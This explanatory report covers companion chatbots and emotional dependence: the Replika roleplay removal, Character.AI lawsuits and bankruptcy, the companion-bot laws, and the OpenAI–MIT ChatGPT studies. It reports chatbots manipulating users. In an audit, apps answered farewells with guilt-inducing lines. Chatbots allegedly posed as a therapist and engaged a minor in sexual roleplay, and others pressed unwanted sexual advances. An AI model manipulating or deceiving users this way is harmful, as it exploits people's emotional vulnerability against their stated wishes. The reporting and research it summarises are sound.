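# Companion chatbots, emotional dependence and whether AI should guard users' long-term wellbeing

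## Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023

Companies design and sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, for ongoing personal relationships. Developers build general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for many tasks, though some people also use them for company. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling in which 27 per cent of Americans reported using chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

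Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it. It is not a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on altered and lost companions, describes dependence between people as excessive reliance that may involve compulsive behaviour and displace other sources of support. It concludes that the evidence on companion chatbots does not establish a clinical disorder. Attachment is a broader term that includes beneficial bonds, from which someone may take comfort and cope better elsewhere as a result. Distress at separation occurs in both dependence and beneficial attachment, so the difference must lie in how the bond affects the rest of a person's life.

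Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalism is limited to choices that are uninformed or involuntary, such as when someone stops a walker who does not know that the bridge ahead is rotten. Hard paternalism also overrides informed and voluntary choices, such as when someone holds back a walker who knows about the rot and still wants to cross.

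### How Replika sold romance

Replika belongs to Luka Inc., a US company whose chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, founded the app. Basic conversation is free. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, list the subscription prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could set the companion's role to friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and the spouse setting prompted them to exchange vows and roleplay married life. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. The subscription included erotic roleplay, meaning sexual or romantic text exchanges in which the chatbot plays a partner. Paid features brought in about $2 million a month, according to a February 2023 Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

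According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, Replika's advertisements promised "NSFW" (not safe for work) content and "spicy selfies", and often addressed people without a partner. In 2021 some users complained that their Replikas had become sexually aggressive and kept starting erotic roleplay after the users had declined. Some reviewers wrote that this happened after they had told the app they were under age, or while they were using the free version, which was not supposed to include such content.

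### The Italian order and its reasons

On 2 February 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, signed an urgent order against Luka, and the authority announced it the next day. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), required the company to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it had done to comply.

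Most of the authority's reasons concerned children. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their age or block users who said they were minors. The terms of service barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18, while the two main app stores rated the app for people over 17. The authority also found that the privacy policy lacked the detail to show the legal basis for Luka's processing of any user's data. A contract could not be that basis for minors, because they cannot make such a contract under Italian law.

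One passage of the order was not limited to children. Luka presented Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and learn to manage stress, and the Garante considered that features affecting a person's mood could increase the risks for emotionally vulnerable people. This is the closest the order comes to discussing emotional dependence. In it, the Garante did not find that adults had become dependent or require Luka to remove erotic roleplay for adults in Italy or anywhere else.

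### Removal without notice

Luka blocked access from Italy and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the order. The company did not tell users beforehand. Companions that had reciprocated sexual messages now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject", including to people with long romantic histories in the app. Users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Users of the free version also wrote that their Replika's personality had changed. Luka may have adjusted the filters several more times in the following days.

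Users on Reddit and Discord said they were in crisis and wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection. Some considered themselves married to their companions. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

A few weeks later, Kuyda explained the change to Motherboard without relying on the Italian order. She said Replika was meant to be a friend and had never been meant to be erotic. But generative models, she said, had come to produce 80 to 90 per cent of the conversation, some people had begun romantic relationships, and the models had carried those exchanges further. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the advertisements.

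### What Luka restored, and for whom

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the order, Kuyda announced a partial reversal. Tong reported for Reuters, in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version of the chatbot. People who joined later would not get this option, but Kuyda promised them a separate app for romantic relationships, which Luka would develop with relationship experts and psychologists. She acknowledged that the original change had hurt people and wrote that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

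Some confusion followed over whether erotic content had returned. On 30 March 2023, Business Insider published a correction reporting that the company denied supporting it. The Garante's final decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises a letter Luka wrote to the Italian authority the next day, which said that Luka had limited sexual conversations and other adult content to users active on 1 February 2023. The denial may have meant only that the company no longer promoted such content, but older accounts did have access to it, as Luka told a regulator that could fine the company.

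Travis Butterworth, a customer in Denver who called his chatbot, Lily Rose, his wife, switched the old version back on at three in the morning. He told Tong that it felt wonderful to have her back, then said he feared the developers would now let her become obsolete.

The cut-off date is odd if the removal was meant to protect users from dependence. Luka restored the feature for established users, including those most attached to it, and withheld it from adults who had not yet formed any bond. The rule applied regardless of how vulnerable a user was.

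### The fine, and Replika since

The Italian case went on for two more years. In June 2023 Luka promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to offer them, once the service reopened, a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. Card payment would serve as a further age check. On 22 June the Garante suspended its block on several conditions, including an age gate, a waiting period to stop refused minors from trying again with a new date of birth, and a way for users to report inappropriate replies.

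The Garante then fined Luka €5 million. Its press release of 19 May 2025, *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot "Replika"* (2025), confirmed the 2023 allegations that Luka had identified no legal basis for processing data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify users' ages. The authority also found the newer age checks deficient and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. A legal challenge to the decision was pending at the time. Because the fine was for breaches of data protection law, the authority did not have to decide whether the app had made anyone dependent.

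Boles wrote in September 2026 that Replika remained banned in Italy, which is hard to reconcile with the suspension of the block in 2023. The company still sells romantic companions elsewhere. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, July 2026) describes how Marigold, a relationship researcher, subscribed to Replika Pro and created a boyfriend called Nate. Luka's known commitments on sexual content, as opposed to romance, date from 2023 and do not establish what sexual content a new subscriber outside Italy can access today.

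### How close users felt, and what they expected to mourn

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues used the episode to study how strongly users bond with companion chatbots. They first posted the work in 2024, and Nature Human Behaviour published an expanded version in 2026.

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users recruited from four Reddit forums about the app. Each participant rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, along with a favourite brand, a favourite app and their Replika. They rated how far they could count on the other when things went wrong and how satisfied they were, and chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best depicted the relationship. On all three measures, Replika ranked above a close friend and everything else except a close family member. Participants also felt about as close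 to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suggested that they were more reclusive than most people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a similar survey in which ChatGPT users placed the assistant below every human relationship.

A second survey asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had permanently ceased to exist, and to rate their reactions out of 100. Mourning for Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Apps, cars, voice assistants and game characters also scored below Replika. The researchers asked about disappointment separately, in case people were using "mourn" to mean something milder. Disappointment at losing Replika did not differ reliably from disappointment at losing a favourite app, a car or a game character, which suggests that the difference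 between Replika and these things was specific to grief.

These respondents were making predictions about an imagined loss. Replika's chief executive worked with the researchers to recruit them by posting the survey on the official forum and Discord channel. Their average age was 51, compared with 31 in the closeness survey. That 20-year gap is a good reason not to treat either sample as representative of Replika's customers.

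### What the Reddit posts can show

The most direct evidence on the removal comes from 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the posts' tone and emotion. Before 3 February, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards, they had about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day, and the share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month.

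The sixfold rise in negative posts overstates the change in mood, because total traffic quadrupled, from 93 posts a day to 374. The negative share of posts rose from roughly 25 to 38 per cent. The 2026 version adds posts about ChatGPT, for a total of 54,861, and compares the 30 days before and after each update. In that version, the negative share on the Replika forum also reaches 38 per cent, but rises from 13 per cent, as Boles reports. In the earlier analysis, the researchers found no comparable change in the same weeks of 2022 or around an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal swing or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the shift.

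The software detected grief only crudely. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 tied it to changes in the Replika and 40 to losing the Replika altogether. Posts with mental health terms, such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, still under one per cent of posts after the removal. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. In the 2026 version, about a fifth of the Replika posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health. All of these counts are based on the wording of the posts, and nobody assessed the writers clinically.

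People who choose to post on a forum about their companion are probably heavier users than most. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an ethics paper from before the removal, warned against treating Reddit's Replika users as representative. Their posts can show that some people grieved, when they began and what they thought they had lost, but not what proportion of Replika's 2.5 million active users felt this way. Users who didn't mind the change, or were glad to be rid of unwanted advances, had little reason to write. Traffic to the forum also jumped, so some of the change in posts may come from distressed people arriving rather than regular posters growing unhappier. A survey of users soon after the update partly addresses this problem. According to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, respondents who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning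 and worse wellbeing. But this is a correlation from one survey, and unhappier people may have been more inclined to see their companion as changed.

### The experiment on restoring the old companion

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Half imagined an update that left their companion the same, and the others imagined one after which it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original.

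Among people whose companion had turned cold, mourning averaged 50.6 without the option to go back and 39.0 with it. The option reduced mourning, but not to the level of people whose companion had not changed, who averaged 16.2 with the option and 8.5 without it. The researchers' explanation is that users mourn when they believe the original companion is gone, and that the option to go back weakens this belief.

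Another experiment, with 302 users, suggests that people can mourn a companion even when it has not lost a feature. Some participants imagined that their companion had improved so much that it could talk with thousands of other people and love more than 600 of them. Their mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change and 21 for an improvement in language skills alone. Both experiments asked about imagined events, and most participants in the first thought of the companion as a friend and paid nothing for it. Nobody has measured how much the real option of March 2023 relieved people like Butterworth.

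### Grief as proof of dependence

On one reading, the grief confirms what regulators feared. Users told researchers they would mourn the app almost as they would a pet, and when the company changed its filters, some wrote about wanting to die. These reactions closely match the definition of emotional dependence.

Users' distress at the change fits the definition of ordinary attachment as well as that of dependence. Attachment theory began as an account of infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. Its four markers are staying close to the other, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and using the bond as a secure base from which to explore and act independently. The theory therefore predicts distress at separation in good bonds too. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots display all four markers, but concedes that the evidence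 for the secure base is the weakest. Pet owners expected to mourn more than Replika users did, and few people would call them dependent for that reason. Telling dependence from attachment would require knowing whether users had been neglecting friends, sleep or work before February 2023, which neither the Reddit posts nor the surveys measured.

Other psychologists doubt that the bonds amount to attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The researchers accepted that the connections can matter a great deal to people, but found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

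De Freitas strengthens the case for worrying about dependence by pointing out that people also have a caregiving system, an urge to protect someone who appears to need them, which a companion chatbot can be built to trigger. An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave, for instance by having the character plead that it existed only for the user. A user in that position loses a comfort by leaving and also feels that they are abandoning someone. Butterworth's fear for Lily Rose's future reflects this kind of protective concern.

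### Harm from the change itself

On the other reading, users had an attachment that did many of them no harm, and the company hurt them by breaking it overnight. The timing of the posts and their language of rejection support this. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on AI in mental health care, treats distress after the sudden withdrawal of a digital support service as a response that may be expected, and as a matter for consumer protection. The 321 posts about refunds fit that view because these users had paid for something that the company then took away. An abrupt change may even cause the clinging that looks like dependence. In attachment theory, people whose source of support becomes unreliable grow anxious and seek more reassurance, and De Freitas suggests that app updates can have this effect.

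The Italian order did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay for consenting adults in other countries. Keeping minors out is easy to defend as soft paternalism, since a child can hardly make an informed choice to start a sexual relationship with a chatbot. Removing the feature for consenting adults would be hard paternalism if Luka did it for their own good. But Luka may have done it to limit its legal exposure, in which case it would be too generous to call the change "protective".

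The two readings are partly compatible. De Freitas told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se", but he thinks it leaves users vulnerable to harm from the company's later decisions. Users' strong bond with the chatbot made the removal dangerous, and the way Luka carried it out caused harm that the company could have reduced.

It is unclear how much a warning would have helped. OpenAI announced in advance that it would replace the model behind ChatGPT in August 2025, and the negative share of posts still rose from 20 to 33 per cent. That rise was smaller than Replika's, but ChatGPT is also a less intimate product. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"; Jiang, 2026) reports that users in China also grieved when platforms withdrew their companions in July 2026 with about 12 days' notice. Control over the ending may matter more than notice of it. *"Death" of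 a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of companion users' online communities, found that people who thought a change was reversible kept trying to repair the companion, while those who chose the ending themselves reached more closure.

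## Character.AI, minors and the laws on emotional reliance

Luka gave each Replika user one companion and controlled how it behaved. On Character.AI, users wrote the companions themselves. They could create a character with its own personality and publish it for others to chat with, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Many characters imitated celebrities or fictional figures, and their replies often included gestures and facial expressions, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story. The chats were open-ended, with no script and no set finish. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. (Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher, is a different person, and puts the platform's active users at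 28 million.)

Many of those users were young. The Information reported that in September 2024 the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff that a slowdown was partly due to the return to school. It also reported that some characters were popular with teenagers for romantic roleplay.

Critics thought the design made users reliant. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural end, and that companions can make people feel protective of them. They also blame companies that train chatbots to maximise engagement, and compare serving a user's immediate desire with giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit. They present these explanations as hypotheses for others to test.

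### The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which she said had knowingly helped develop the product.

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), delivered to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, Garcia alleged that the chatbot had engaged her son in sexual roleplay, presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said the company had sought children's emotional dependence by designing chatbots with human mannerisms and detailed memories that flattered children constantly and acted possessively, alienating them from the people around them. She also alleged that the platform had no means of protecting her son or alerting an adult when he confided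 suicidal thoughts. She cited reports that users spent more than two hours a day on the platform on average, but long hours alone do not show dependence, because people can spend as long on an absorbing hobby.

The company's main defense in court was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from the US think tank AEI, the company argued that courts had regularly dismissed claims against media companies over allegedly harmful speech, even when the claim involved a minor's suicide, and that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. The company also said it cared deeply about its users' safety.

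On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on those grounds. *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (Akin Gump, 2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among the claims. In her order, quoted by Courthouse News, Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind these chatbots.) But she limited this to the present stage of the case. She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, according to an Associated Press story on the site of the Free Speech Center at MTSU. She accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, according to the law firm note *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (Winston & Strawn, 2025).

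At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The order therefore does not decide whether Sewell was dependent on the chatbot or whether the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided either question.

### The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). It set a deadline of 25 November and limited minors to two hours of chat a day until then. Afterwards they could still make stories and videos with the characters. Child safety advocates praised the move, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)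 reported questions about how the company would verify ages. The Kentucky Attorney General later alleged in a lawsuit that the Stories feature still let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters.

Luka had given Replika users no warning, whereas Character.AI gave minors almost four weeks' notice and set a daily limit in the meantime. Teenagers were still unhappy, according to Tom Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. This article is much weaker evidence than the thousands of posts on Replika's forums, and it does not show how many teenagers grieved, did not mind or moved to another app.

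### Bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running.

The assets Character.AI put up for sale included its users' conversations. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Some of the chats were with "therapist" characters and dealt with self-harm or eating disorders. In its privacy policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, and the proposed contract did not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, as Constantin reported in *Character.AI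 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026). In November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to leave out children's conversations and other sensitive information.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder when the LLC had existed for one day. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the judge approved the bidder on condition that the company name its backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

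Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Under the announced terms, Smirks and Pangs will receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18 accounts or associated data. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

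The exclusion can only work for minors whom the company has identified. It also doesn't address what the AI models, which are part of the sale, learned from children's chats. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Bryan Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models. For adults, privacy and attachment conflict, because someone who wants to keep a companion needs the new owner to have the chat history. Without it, the character could not draw on their past conversations.

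### What companion apps write when a user says goodbye

Garcia alleged that the company designed its chatbots to keep children using them. The best evidence on how companion apps respond when a user leaves comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app included as a contrast. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified each reply to the goodbye by hand.

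Across the first five apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish had none, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31 per cent. Some summaries, including De Freitas's own later paper, leave Flourish out and describe this as an audit of five apps.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, sent a farewell and received a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. People who received the neutral goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average.

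| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
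| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% | Not tested |

The paper's headline figure is that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the time participants stayed rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

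The experiment cannot show that such replies make people dependent over months, because no participant had a relationship with the chatbot. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, so the results do not support De Freitas's later idea that companion apps exploit the urge to care for someone in need. But a fifteen-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a weak test of that idea, and De Freitas predicts a stronger effect among users who are already attached to their chatbot.

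The audit does not prove intent. Users write the characters on Character.AI, and a model trained on fiction may produce clingy lines without anyone at the company asking for them. But Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. Companies also have little commercial reason to drop the most effective tactic, the fear-of-missing-out line. In another experiment with 1,137 adults, the needier and more coercive lines made people more likely than a neutral goodbye did to say they would quit the app, but the fear-of-missing-out line did not.

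### What the laws require

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New York passed a second law, S9051B, in October. China's rules date from July 2026, and the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September.

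| Law | Whom it protects | Does it reach general-purpose assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Only those that can sustain a relationship with the user |
| New York, first law | All users | Only those that can sustain a relationship with the user |
| New York, S9051B | Under-18s | Yes, with exceptions |
| Ten other states | All users; all but Rhode Island add duties for minors | Clearly in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover any bot that simulates human conversation |
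| China | All users | Only where they offer sustained emotional interaction; task tools are exempt |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors | Yes, if minors can use them |

All 12 earlier state laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, as does China. Washington also forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. These notices prevent deception, but they may do little about attachment. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was "an AI, a program, a machine" and still worried about what would happen to her.

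The laws differ more on reminders during long chats. At least every three hours, California's SB 243 requires providers to tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. New York's first law sets the same interval for users of all ages but only requires a reminder that the companion is not human. China requires a reminder about time spent every two hours, also for all users.

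All 12 state laws also require a crisis protocol, under which the provider must detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Oregon further expects providers to draw on clinical expertise when a user continues to express such thoughts after a referral. These protocols protect both adults and minors. They deal with emergencies, which may or may not be related to dependence.

Rules against features that foster dependence mostly protect minors. Many of the state laws require "reasonable measures" against emotional manipulation or rewards for spending longer in the app. New York's S9051B is stricter. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), it restricts 12 kinds of feature for under-18s, including simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions. It also limits the use of personal information that a child disclosed more than 12 hours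 earlier or in a previous session. The EU proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it.

China is unusual in applying its rules on dependence to adults. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), a state media account, providers must show an alert when a user displays signs of excessive dependence. When someone asks to stop, the service must end at once and may not try to keep them talking. That would probably outlaw the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Yang mentions no ban on romance with AI. Three large Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended custom companions, including romantic ones, and journalists who reported a ban may have mistaken the companies' reaction for the rules.

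### The case for treating minors differently

The case for soft paternalism is strongest for children. De Freitas argues that adolescents are especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity outpaces their impulse control. He also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers in which 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and a third had chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation.

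In the same survey, 12 per cent used companions for emotional or mental health support and 18 per cent to practise social interactions, and a ban takes those uses away too. It also affects adults, because providers have to find out which users are children. Brinsa writes that under S9051B every user gets the child's version until proven an adult. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict homework help and coding assistants, and that its vague wording raises First Amendment concerns.

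Age is a better reason for restricting sexual roleplay than for restricting manipulative replies when users say goodbye. Keeping sexual roleplay from children leaves adults free to choose it. But the people who stayed longer after a manipulative reply were all adults, and they had just said they wanted to leave. Protecting adults from such replies is hardly paternalistic, because it enforces their own stated wish.

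### Defining and testing for emotional dependence

The EU proposal would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) doubts that providers can tell in advance where attachment turns into dependence. He imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, and the harm may take months to appear. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

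A provider also sees only the chats, not what happens to the user's sleep, schoolwork and friendships. Researchers can ask trial participants about some of this over several weeks, but a company can hardly run a trial before every update. China requires providers to spot signs of excessive dependence, which is difficult for the same reason, and the required alert only tells the user that the content comes from an AI.

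New York avoids the definition by listing features, which is easier to check but also catches harmless behaviour. Brinsa takes two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. A chatbot might also be barred from using a peanut allergy a child mentioned yesterday to warn them about a candy bar today. The law covers behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a single odd reply might break it, and testing can't rule out such a reply from a language model. California's newer law, SB 1119, generally requires reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits instead. This gives a careful company a defence but makes the outcome for a particular child harder to police.

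A rule on how companions respond when users say goodbye is much easier to test. De Freitas and colleagues needed only a short conversation and a farewell to test each app, and their two coders agreed on nearly every reply. A regulator could repeat the exercise on any app, for adults as well as children. But the test would not detect a user's reliance on a companion that says goodbye politely, even if the user has nobody else to talk to.

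## What the OpenAI–MIT studies and later trials found

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT. In the first, OpenAI searched users' conversations for affective use, in which the user seeks or expresses emotion, such as affection or a need for comfort. In the second, the two organisations recruited people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and asked them about their loneliness, social lives and reliance on the chatbot.

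### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage affective use. To avoid reading anyone's chats, they built 25 classifiers. Each prompts a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name like "honey". Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of a person's life. The software applies the other 20, which are narrower, only to conversations that a related broad classifier has flagged.

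OpenAI made about 36 million classifications this way, covering more than 3 million conversations. In the March 2025 release, Phang and colleagues had reported more than 4 million conversations. The announcement OpenAI wrote with MIT, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably means classifications.

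The researchers compared heavy users of the voice mode with a random sample of its other users. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day. A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, including 1,743 from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

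The groups differed more in their conversations, where heavy users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often as the random sample. But the majority of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. People who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed affection and sought support more often in their chats, although the researchers could match survey answers to conversations for only about 400 users.

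Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for up to three months to see whether their use became more emotional. For most users it stayed level or became less emotional, though for a small group it became more emotional. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use gradually draws everyone into a relationship with the chatbot. But the researchers knew almost nothing about users' lives, so they could not tell whether an increase was caused by ChatGPT's behaviour or by something like a bereavement.

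The 6,000 people were among the heaviest users of one feature, so the share of them with highly emotional chats does not apply to ChatGPT users in general, for whom it is presumably lower. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny fraction would be many people.

### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in a separate paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The results cover only the 981 people (39 per cent) who finished, each of whom received $100.

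The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, and an average of 109 people finished in each. A third of participants used text, a third used a voice version instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, and the rest used a voice version instructed to be more engaging than usual. Within each group, some people received a personal topic every day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory". Others received a practical topic, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Everyone was free to use the account beyond the daily task.

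The researchers averaged participants' questionnaire answers into four scores, with higher scores meaning more of what was measured. The last column of the table gives the regression coefficient for daily time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial | −0.05 |
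| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week one | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week one | 0.04 |

All four coefficients link more time with ChatGPT to worse outcomes. Emotional dependence and problematic use are scored over the same range, so their coefficients can be compared, and time had a stronger link with dependence. But a coefficient's size depends on the units of measurement, so 0.10 can't be called large or small without knowing them. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so it would be a mistake to scale these numbers up to someone who talks to a companion for two hours.

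Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total usage time, which gives a rougher comparison but one that is easier to read. In the groups with the most use, socialising fell and both dependence and problematic use rose, by statistically significant amounts. Most other participants used the chatbot for little more than the required minimum time.

### Voice and personal topics

The first version of the trial paper, in March 2025, found that among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either the warm or the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, and had less problematic use. People with personal topics were lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they were also less dependent. With heavier use, the differences linked to personal topics faded, and people using the neutral voice socialised less and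 had more problematic use than text users.

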